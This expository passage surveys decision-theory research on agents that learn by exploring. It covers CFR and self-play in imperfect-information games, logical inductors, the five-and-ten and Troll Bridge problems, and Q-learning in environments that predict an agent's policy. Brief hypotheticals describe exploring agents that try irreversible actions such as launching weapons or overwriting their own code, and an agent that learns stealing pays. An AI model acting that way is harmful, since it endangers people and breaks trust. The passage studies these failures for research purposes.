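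CFR is still being improved for games small enough to store in a table. *GPU-CFR (2026)* presents a version that runs 80 times faster on graphics processors. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to find another variant of CFR. AlphaEvolve repeatedly has a language model rewrite code and keeps the versions that score well. In 15 of 18 games, some with three or four players, the variant had the lowest error of all the methods compared.

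One of the variant's most important features is that it waits 500 iterations before it starts averaging strategies, so poor early strategies don't affect the result. Without this delay, its error was typically about 100 times larger on games that the search had not used.

CFR is also still used inside larger programs. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. Nguyen and colleagues report that Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than people, uses a predictive variant of CFR to find equilibria.

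For the largest games, however, policy gradient methods are now strong competitors. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Stratego and the card game Dou Dizhu have too much hidden information, too many moves and too long a course of play for CFR to expand the game tree efficiently. Several programs have since done well by playing against themselves:

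- Ataraxos, which *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information (2025)* describes, learned Stratego for a few thousand dollars. It combines self-play with a network that estimates the hidden pieces and a search before each move.
- Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.
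- Fan and Farina's own program beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, at two-player no-limit hold'em without searching ahead during play.

Fan and Farina changed how the program estimates advantages. Equilibrium strategies in these games are random, so generalized advantage estimation picks up noise from both players' later moves, even if the value network is perfect. Their version averages over the possible later moves, as Expected SARSA does.

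Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared methods in 7,000 training runs on five games. The games were small enough to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. ESCHER, a neural method based on CFR, did not outperform well-tuned general policy gradient methods such as PPO, and neither did three other specialized methods. Because the comparison covered networks that learn from sampled games, it is not evidence against CFR with a table, which Rudolph and colleagues say is widely regarded as the best method where a table is practical.

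One proposed source of the difficulty is sampling. A table-based program can calculate the value of every move, but a program that learns only from sampled games must correct for how likely it was to sample each one. The most direct neural version of CFR does this with importance weights over whole games, which vary enormously when games are long. ESCHER avoids these weights by choosing the learning player's moves uniformly at random while it gathers data, but in a long game, random moves rarely lead to the positions that matter.

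## Forced exploration as a cure for spurious counterfactuals

Counterfactual regret minimization can value every move because the program has the rules of the game and plays both sides. An agent that reasons about its own code as part of the world has no such rules, and a spurious proof can lead it to take the smaller bill. An obvious remedy is to make the agent take every action with at least some small probability ε, as with the greedy bandit learner. Researchers have studied this mainly for agents built on logical inductors, which learn from experience but also reason about mathematics and about themselves.

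### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) replace that requirement with a weaker one, which they describe as a market.

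Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the statement. Computer programs called traders buy and sell the shares while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

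Many useful properties follow. If the inductor kept underpricing an easily generated series of theorems, a trader could buy the shares and profit when the proofs arrived, so the inductor learns to give such theorems high probabilities before they are proved. It also learns what its own prices are. For example, the price of the sentence "the inductor gives this sentence a probability below 80%" approaches 80 cents, because traders would sell at a higher price, where the sentence is false, and buy at a lower price, where it is true.

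Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor does not make decisions, and that it is unclear whether it has good beliefs about what would follow from a false statement. An agent that uses one to choose between actions needs good beliefs about what would happen if it took the actions it rejects.

### A rich trader and a void bet

Traders can bet on B given A using ordinary shares. If the price of B given A is 40 cents, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.4 shares of A. If A is true, the trader gains 60 cents when B is true and loses 40 cents when B is false. If A is false, both shares are worthless, so the bet is void.

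*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) uses void bets to recreate the five-and-ten problem without a self-fulfilling proof. Every day, the agent takes the bill with the higher expected payoff according to the inductor. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.

1. The rich trader bets that taking the five pays $5 and that taking the ten pays nothing.
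2. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the five.
3. The bet about the five was accurate, so the trader loses nothing on it.
4. The bet about the ten is void, so the trader loses nothing on that either.
5. The trader is as rich as before and does the same the next day.

This shows only that some logical inductors would fail. A commenter on the post defends it, saying that a worst-case analysis is often the best available because the market's behaviour is hard to work out in detail. Another points out that an inductor could solve this problem if it gave every proved statement a probability of 1, since "taking the ten pays $10" is easy to prove. But the example stands in for harder problems where no such proof is available.

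*passing troll bridge* identifies a gap in the construction. In the standard algorithm, traders may buy unlimited shares in a statement once it has been proved, because they can't lose money on it. So when a proof appears that the ten pays $10, a trader with little money can outbid the rich one. The post still suggests that an inductor might settle on either bill, depending on the order in which proofs arrive.

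Judged by its stated goal of making money, the agent makes a mistake every day. This is true even though one could also describe the rich trader as giving the agent a preference for the five, since a different distribution of starting money would lead it to take the ten.

### How exploration settles the bets

If the agent takes the ten on a random 1% of days, the rich trader's bets about the ten count on those days. If the trader sells ten bets a day to hold the price of "the ten pays $10, given that the agent takes it" at 1 cent, it loses 99 cents per bet, or $9.90 in total, each day the agent takes the ten. A trader with $1,000 would run out of money after about 101 such days, which would take around 10,000 days. Garrabrant reports that an exploring agent converges to taking the ten on all but a proportion ε of days.

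The agent has to actually take each action sometimes, not just be uncertain about whether it will. One reader of the post suggested adding traders who keep the probability of each action above ε. But a bet about what would follow from an action is void if the agent doesn't take it, so a trader who bet wrongly loses no money, however likely the action seemed beforehand.

If the agent explores very rarely, its estimates will be poor. *Musings on Exploration* explains that calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the condition, which magnifies errors when that probability is small. If the agent takes the ten 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the probability that it takes the ten and gets $10 becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability that it gets $10 given that it takes the ten.

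Proof-based agents have a similar device, the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. The self-fulfilling proof about the two bills depended on showing that the agent takes the five and therefore not the ten. Under the chicken rule, a proof that the agent does not take the ten would make it take the ten, so a consistent proof system contains no such proof. The rule therefore never triggers in a consistent agent and loses it no money, whereas an exploring agent gets less money each time it takes the five unnecessarily.

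*Troll Bridge*, a post presenting Sam Eisenstat's results, connects the chicken rule to random exploration through a series of small changes. Under the chicken rule, the agent takes an action if it proves that it won't. It could instead take the action if it gives it a probability of 0, if it gives it a probability below ε, or, finally, at random with probability ε. The chicken rule stops the agent from ruling out an action by proof, and random exploration gives it experience of the action.

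### Why the agent must not foresee its exploration

Demski and Garrabrant stress that exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it explored on every hundredth day, the rich trader could bet only on the other days, when the agent never takes the ten. All the trader's bets about the ten would be void, and the agent would keep taking the five on 99 days out of 100. It would have plenty of experience with the ten but would treat exploration days as a separate case. Demski and Garrabrant recommend making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, so that it can't confidently predict its own choice.

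The same problem can arise if ε shrinks over time. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so it never stops exploring altogether. But the rich trader could bet only on days 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of explorations on all these days together is

1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

The agent therefore has at least a 99.8% chance of never exploring on any of those days, in which case the bets are never tested. A slower decline in ε would not help, because the trader could choose a sparser set of days.

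In Q-learning, a 1/n exploration schedule can work because the agent counts its visits to each state separately. A logical inductor has no fixed list of states, and any easily computed set of days can act as a state. The solution is for the agent to explore infinitely often on every such set, which it can do even if the overall proportion of exploration days falls to zero. Mistakes on a very sparse set of days hardly affect the agent's average payoff, but they could be serious if those days included its most important decisions.

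### When the predictor can't foresee it either

Garrabrant then changes the payoffs so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger reward if a predictor predicts that it will take the five. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore.

For example, suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the five. It takes its usual bill 99% of the time and the other bill 1% of the time:

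| Usual action | Bonus from the prediction | Payoff on days it takes the five | Payoff on days it takes the ten | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five | $99 | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| Take the ten | $1 | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

The prediction is the same on exploration days as on ordinary ones, so the agent earns $5 more on days when it takes the ten, whatever it usually does. It therefore learns to take the ten and ends up with about $11 a day instead of $104.

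This is a side effect of what makes exploration useful. Like random assignment in an experiment, random exploration breaks the link between the agent's action and everything that depends on its usual behaviour, including the prediction. Garrabrant remarks in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), his post with Demski, that a true source of randomness lets an agent follow causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

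A two-boxer would therefore say that the agent has learned the truth, since the prediction is fixed on any given day and the ten is worth $5 more. But exploration was meant to correct false beliefs about untaken actions. Here it also leads the agent to adopt the two-boxer's view of what acting differently means, and agents that act on that view earn less.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which an agent that sometimes explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants to hire someone who would never steal. If the agent steals only when exploring at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent would learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if it then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire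 it.

Cooperation can break down in the same way. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally capable opponent that tries to copy it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. At first both cooperate. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so each one earns the agent 3 instead of 2, and the agent learns to defect more often. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, so both get 1. The agent does not attribute the loss to its own defection, because on any given day its exploratory choices don't affect what the opponent does.

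If the predictor could foresee exploration, the agent in the example with the $100 bonus would learn to take the five, because exploring the five would pay $105 and exploring the ten would pay $10. To learn this, the agent needs exploration that the predictor can foresee but the agent can't.

### Trials that can't be undone

Exploration can also be dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that an agent shouldn't try at random: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. If an agent takes a fatal action with probability 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 10,000 days and 99.3% after 50,000.

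The post argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to outweigh the drawbacks and does not expect irreversible harm. It takes as its model AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximizes its expected total reward. But AIXI can also get stuck. If it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular routine leads to disaster, it never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. The post proposes letting the agent ask a human whenever it suspects a trap, and having it rely on indirect evidence about dangers, such as small nuclear tests that show what a full arsenal would do.

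Garrabrant describes another option, in which an agent with a source of randomness simulates what would have happened if its random draws had made it explore. The agent could then learn from the simulations while hardly ever exploring in reality. This assumes that the real environment does not respond to what the agent does in the simulated ones, which would be false if an interviewer could run the same simulations.

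### A troll that punishes exploration

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which exploration causes a new spurious counterfactual. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Exploring counts as a dumb reason, and so does crossing because of a rule that makes the agent take any action to which it gives a probability of 0. Otherwise, the agent does whatever has the higher expected payoff, and it believes anything it can prove. The argument is:

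1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway.
3. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it did not cross for the payoff. It must have crossed because of exploration or the zero-probability rule.
4. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
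6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It therefore refuses to cross except when it explores.

The agent does not weigh the risk against the payoff. It would give up a payoff of 10 to avoid the explosion even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. The post reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor could cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, then find this proof and stop crossing.

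One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sensible, because crossing would show that its logic is inconsistent, and the troll punishes inconsistency. According to the reply, the situation is like chess, where a player judging a move must work out what would follow from it without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because the player avoids it. The reply includes the caveat that following this principle would not by itself get the agent across the bridge.

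*Musings on Exploration* argues that the test is unfair. A troll could target most bandit algorithms similarly, for example by blowing up the bridge whenever the learner crosses mainly for information. No agent can learn from experiments if someone sabotages all of them. This is a good reason not to require agents to succeed at Troll Bridge, but it does not explain why an agent that has crossed safely many times should become certain that crossing is disastrous.

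An ordinary reinforcement learner does not reason by proof. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it keeps crossing and earning 10. If the estimate is too low, it crosses only when it explores, the bridge blows up every time, and it learns to stay away. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that a troll can fool such learners but does not consider this the point of the problem. The learner draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading experience, while the logical agent draws its conclusion despite its experience. A learner without built-in logic could still become vulnerable if it came to trust proofs because they had been reliable.

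Two proposals aim to get logical agents across the bridge. *passing troll bridge* limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. A proof that the bridge will explode then no longer guarantees that the agent believes it, so step 3 fails. A rich trader that bets on a safe crossing can keep the agent crossing. However, the argument relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal funds, and the post calls the design "horribly hacky". *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* would stop calculating the values of actions from conditional probabilities. The values would have to agree with those probabilities in real situations but could differ from them in hypothetical ones. The post does not explain how to construct such values.

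### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* tries to fix the failures that arise when the environment predicts the agent by making exploration easy to foresee, so that the agent learns what happens when others expect its action. The paper identifies two problems with this approach. First, if the agent can also foresee its exploration, its bets about other actions are void again. Second, in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that can foresee cooperation can defect, so the agent would still learn to defect.

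For the second problem, the post suggests exploring over policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to. With the payoffs above and a margin of one percentage point, an opponent that always defects gets 1.02 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 2. When the agent explores NicerBot, the opponent can see this and has a reason to cooperate, so the agent learns that NicerBot works well.

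This works only against some opponents. Agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot, because they treat its move as independent of their own. A more strategic opponent might also defect until the agent explored an even more generous policy.

For the first problem, the agent could choose its policy using an earlier state of the market. That market can't predict its own exploration, but a predictor with more computing time can. The policy then determines how the agent responds to the beliefs of the later, better-informed market. It is hard to decide how early a state to use, because an early market may have poor beliefs and the post gives no precise test for when they are good enough.

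*An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that exploration also fails if it happens early. The later market then has the information about whether the agent explored, and it assigns probability zero to some of the agent's actions. Probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined, which is the problem that exploration was supposed to solve. The post offers an environment for studying this problem but no solution.

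Being predictable is also not always good. Random exploration breaks the link between an agent's choice and another player's prediction of it. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* observes that an agent should preserve this link in the prisoner's dilemma but break it when an opponent wins by guessing its move.

### Judging promises instead of untaken actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid assigning rewards to untaken actions at all. Their agent considers many hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It has to meet two requirements:

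- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

With dollars divided by ten, the bills in the five-and-ten problem pay 0.5 and 1. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" always holds, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Since it must not overestimate its rewards, it must earn 1 on average, which requires taking the ten in nearly every round.

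An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and receives the reward. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list. Suppose the first hypothesis is rich and recommends the five with a promise of 0.5, and the second starts with no money and recommends the ten with a promise of 1. After four rounds, the second has accumulated 0.52 in allowances and outbids the first. It pays 0.52, receives 1, and can bid its full promise from then on.

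The rich hypothesis can make promises only about the five, so it can't keep the agent away from the ten. Hypotheses in this auction, unlike traders in a logical inductor, can't bet on what an untaken action would pay. The agent also needs no random exploration, because the auction determines which hypotheses it tests.

The promises also make up for the lack of randomness. Suppose the agent happens to test a good policy mostly in rounds where all the options are poor. Comparing average rewards would make that policy look worse than a bad one tested in better rounds. Comparing each reward with the promise made for that round avoids this error.

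The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, which can be very long. If the hypothesis that recommends the ten were tenth on the list instead of second, with the same allowances, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to outbid a rich rival. A different allowance could shorten the wait for this hypothesis, but some hypotheses must always come late.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis "take only the closed box and get a million" holds as long as the predictor foresees the choice, including in rounds when the agent is only testing the hypothesis. If the predictor expected two-boxing during a test of one-boxing, the closed box would be empty and the hypothesis would fail, so a predictor that can't foresee the agent's tests is still a problem.

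Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem allows anything from full cooperation to almost constant defection and doesn't determine which will occur. Exploration also remains dangerous, because the agent cares only about the current round and has to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, even if the recommended action could destroy the agent.

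Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize. Their objection is to a theory of rationality that requires it, particularly one that tells agents to minimize regret. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than that:

| p | First option pays | Second option pays | Average reward | Regret |
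|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that always takes the first option gets the most reward but also has the most regret, because the second option would have given more. It would have no regret if it always took the second option, but only because both options would then give the lowest possible reward.

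### Is exploration a hack?

One commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration "a hack" and argues that a good decision theory shouldn't need an agent that sometimes acts at random. In the commenter's view, the agent's natural uncertainty should be enough, because until it finishes thinking it might still find a good argument for any option.

Another reader asks why, in that case, nearly all bandit algorithms try apparently inferior options to avoid underestimating them. The first reader's side replies that a bandit learner faces many rounds, so what it learns early helps it later. This differs from exploring in a one-off decision only to make the value of each action well defined.

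This distinction is sound, but it is not an argument against exploration for the rich trader, which faces the same choice every day and lacks the information a trial would provide. Its uncertainty wouldn't help either, since bets about the ten stay void until the agent takes it. The objection is stronger for an agent that chooses only once, because a random choice of the ten would come too late to inform its decision.

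Even then, the agent might learn from other agents' exploration. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same two bills, and see what happens when the smaller agent takes each. Only a few agents would then have to make the risky choice themselves. The reply is that the usual design makes every agent keep exploring forever, however much it has learned from simpler ones.

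## What action-value learners do when the environment predicts their policy

Logical inductors are theoretical tools, but ordinary reinforcement learners can also face environments that predict their behavior. The convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover this case, because it assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Bell and colleagues analyzed how Q-learning and similar methods behave when this assumption fails. One of their examples is a self-driving car that other drivers treat differently once they know how cautious it is.

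### Newcomblike decision processes

In a Newcomblike decision process, the reward and the probability of each next state can depend directly on the agent's policy π, as well as on the state and action. The reward for taking action a in state s is therefore written R(s,a,π).

These rules cover every action, including those that π never takes. The value of an untaken action is the expected return from taking it while the environment responds to π. The environment can respond in any way, and it need not contain the goal-pursuing second player that a game-theoretic model would assume.

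In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the open box contains 5. The agent takes only the closed box with probability p. The predictor can read p but can't foresee the agent's random draw, and it puts 10 in the closed box with probability p. The average payoffs are:

- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 5 + 10p
- the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

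| p | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under any given policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the average payoff rises with p, so the best policy is to always take one box.

This breaks a rule that Q-learning relies on. In a Markov environment, the value of a state under the best policy equals the highest action value there. In this problem, the best policy earns 10, but the highest action value under that policy is 15. An agent that regularly tried to collect the 15 would change p, and the 15 would no longer be available.

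### The same problem with three estimators

A Q-learner that starts at p = 0.5 learns that taking one box pays 5 on average and taking both pays 10, so it takes one box less often. At p = 0.1 the averages are 1 and 6, so p keeps falling. As long as its estimates keep up with changes in its policy, the learner ends at p = 0 and earns 5 per round, instead of the 10 it would earn by always taking one box. Its earnings fall along the way, but the values of both actions fall by the same amount, so taking both boxes always looks better by 5.

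Off-policy evaluation fails in the same way. Suppose a log contains 1,000 rounds from a policy with p = 0.1. The agent took one box in 100 rounds, earning an average of 1, and both boxes in 900, earning an average of 6. To evaluate "always take one box", importance sampling gives each one-box record a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the others a weight of 0. The estimate is 100 × 10 × 1/1,000 = 1. The estimate for "always take both" is 6. If deployed, "always take one box" would earn an average of 10 and "always take both" would earn 5.

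The log contains both actions, the analyst knows the action probabilities, and no hidden factor influences the agent's random draw. The only assumption that fails is that the environment would respond to the new policy as it did to the old one. A doubly robust estimator would give the same estimates, because a model fitted to the log would also predict 1 and 6, and the weighted records would match those predictions.

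At p = 0.5, the state value is 7.5, so the advantages are −2.5 for one box and +2.5 for both. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as in the example with the two bills, the average policy gradient update is

p(1 − p) · [10p − (5 + 10p)] = −5p(1 − p)

The average payoff is 5 + 5p, so its true slope with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p). The update is −5p(1 − p), which has the right size but the wrong sign. It omits the 10p(1 − p) that comes from p raising the payoff of both actions. The usual derivation leaves this term out because it assumes that rewards don't depend on θ.

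All three estimates are accurate for the policy that produced the data. For example, an agent with p = 0.1 gets 1 on average in the rounds when it takes one box. The estimates are misleading only when used to decide how to change the policy.

Regret can be even less informative. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which both options pay 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability of taking the first. Because the two payoffs are always equal, every learner has zero regret. Yet an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 per round, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25.

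### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a concept from philosophy, to describe the possible end points of learning. Some decision theorists hold that a decision is rational only if it is ratifiable, meaning that the act it selects still looks best once the agent takes the decision itself into account. In reinforcement learning, the policy corresponds to the decision and the sampled action to the act.

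A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest value available under π. In Newcomb's problem, only "always take both boxes" meets this condition. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. They assume two things about the learner:

- It is greedy in the limit, so the chance that it takes an action with a clearly lower estimate shrinks to 0.
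- If its policy converges, its value estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the policy converges to a policy that takes action a with positive probability, although action b is worth more under that policy.
2. The estimates converge to the true values, so from some point on the estimate for b exceeds the estimate for a by a clear margin.
3. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes a with a probability that shrinks to 0.
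4. This contradicts step 1.

Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA with values stored in a table meet the second condition if they explore infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. Continuity means that a small change in the action probabilities causes only a small change in the response. A predictor that estimates these probabilities by running the agent's program many times responds continuously. The theorem also covers neural networks whose estimates become accurate.

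Every continuous problem has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to prove that equilibria exist. Some problems have several. The game from the section on teams, where two copies score 2 if both choose a and 1 if both choose b, has three: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. The mixed policy scores 2/3 on average, less than either of the others.

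A ratifiable policy can get far less reward than the best policy. In an example from Bell and colleagues, the first of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, minus 100(p − 1/2)² in both cases, where p is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy has p = 0.505 and averages about 0.5 per round. But the first action is better by 1 at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take it, which averages −24.

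### When a lack of exploration helps

A weaker theorem covers learners that may stop trying some actions. If the estimates become accurate only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often, the limiting policy must be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same value, whatever the values of the other actions. Every policy that takes only one action in each state meets this condition, including "always take one box".

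So a learner can stay with one box if it never finds out what both boxes would pay. Suppose a greedy learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each action and happens to take one box first. The predictor reads p = 1 and fills the box, so the learner gets 10 and takes one box from then on. Its estimate of 0 for taking both boxes is false, because under its current policy they would pay 15. This is a spurious counterfactual, like the greedy learner's estimate of 0 for the ten-dollar bill, but here it raises the learner's earnings. Exploration would correct the estimate, which could lead the learner to the worse policy.

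The policy with p = 0.505 takes both actions, and their values differ by 1, so it is not weakly ratifiable and no learner of this kind can converge to it.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous problem, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues examine four further problems, which compare with Newcomb's problem as follows:

| Problem | Ratifiable policy and its average payoff | Best policy and its average payoff | Result for learners |
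|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes: 5 | One box: 10 | Proved: a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to both boxes |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time: 5 | The same | Proved: ε-greedy learners that keep exploring do not converge |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo 2/3 of the time: 6.67 | The same | Experiment: softmax learners converge if they cool slowly |
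| Repellor Problem | Each action 1/3 of the time: 2.03 | The same | Proved: a class of learners that includes softmax does not converge |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move 1/3 of the time: −3 | Always the same move: 0 | Conjectured: softmax learners do not converge |

In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper also discussed, Death will come for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it survives if Death goes to the other city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the agent's policy. If the agent stays with probability d, Death goes to Damascus with probability d. Survival is worth 10, so staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. The two values are equal only at d = 1/2, where the agent survives half the time.

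An ε-greedy learner with a shrinking ε can't settle there, because it always strongly favours one city. Instead, it keeps switching which city it favours. Its visits may look evenly mixed over many rounds, but Death reads its current policy. With ε = 0.1, the learner goes to its less favoured city only 5% of the time and earns 0.95 per round, compared with 5 for mixing evenly.

Continuity also matters in this problem. If Death always went to the city the agent was more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, no policy would be ratifiable. When d is at least 1/2, Death goes to Damascus, so the agent should always flee to Aleppo. When d is below 1/2, Death goes to Aleppo, so the agent should always stay in Damascus.

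A softmax learner can randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a and Damascus is worth 10a, so the values are equal at a = 2/3. The temperature on round n was n to the power of minus k, where a larger k means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. The correct value, at a = 2/3, is 6.67, and an agent that always went to Aleppo would get 5.

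They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of k, and 510,000 for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55. With slow enough cooling, the learner reliably reached the mixed policy. The success rate had a sharp bend at k = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues report as a real effect but do not explain. One likely reason is that random errors in an average shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so if the temperature falls faster than that, small errors in the estimates are enough to push the policy to one extreme.

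Slow cooling doesn't always help, as Bell and colleagues show with their Repellor Problem. Each of its three actions is worth the probability that the policy takes the next action in the cycle, plus a bonus when all three probabilities are above 1/4. The bonus is largest near an even mixture but also proportional to the action's own probability, so if one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, its value rises and the learner takes it still more often. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy and earns the most, yet learning pushes the policy away from it. The proof of non-convergence covers learners that explore infinitely often, use the same learning rate for all actions, and become ever more sensitive to differences between their value estimates. A softmax learner whose temperature falls to 0 meets the last condition.

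In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. If the agent always plays the same move, every round is a draw. But if that move is rock, for example, the agent would gain by switching to paper while the opponent kept playing rock. Only the even mixture is ratifiable, and it has the lowest average payoff of any policy. Each pair of different moves produces wins and losses equally often, so a policy that plays the three moves with probabilities p, q and r has an average payoff of −9(pq + pr + qr). The sum in parentheses is largest when the probabilities are equal.

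Bell and colleagues ran a softmax learner five times, using average past rewards as its values and a temperature of 1/log t on round t. Its probability of playing rock did not settle. They also ran an ε-greedy learner five times with ε = 0.01. It switched between moves in cycles that grew longer, probably because each new reward changes a long-run average less. They believe even the proportion of rounds in which this learner plays rock never converges, but they have not proved this.

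The ε-greedy learner benefits from failing to converge. At any moment it plays one move 99% of the time, so it loses about 0.09 per round, whereas it would lose 3 per round at the even mixture.

### How often a restless learner takes each action

Even if a learner's policy never converges, the share of rounds in which it takes each action may still converge. For single-state problems and learners that become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that if several actions have a positive share in the limit, the learner would get the same reward by always taking any one of them. In Newcomb's problem those rewards are 10 and 5, so if the shares converge, the learner must end up taking one of the two choices almost always.

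An action-value learner need not settle on taking both boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates each action's value as the average of all past rewards from that action, and ε shrinks over time. If the learner has taken one box for a long time, its estimate for taking one box is close to 10.

1. The learner explores and takes both boxes for the first time. The predictor expected one box, so the learner gets 15.
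2. Both boxes now have the higher estimate, and the learner switches to taking them.
3. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the closed box empty. The learner gets 5, which lowers the estimate for both boxes to 10, and then 5 again, which lowers it to 8.3.
4. The learner returns to taking one box, whose estimate has hardly changed.

Each later exploration likewise leads to only a few rounds in which the learner takes both boxes. As explorations become rarer, the learner takes one box in nearly every round and earns almost 10 on average. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the learner never stops switching, and with the results on long-run shares, which allow a learner to abandon an action that yields little reward once it becomes the policy.

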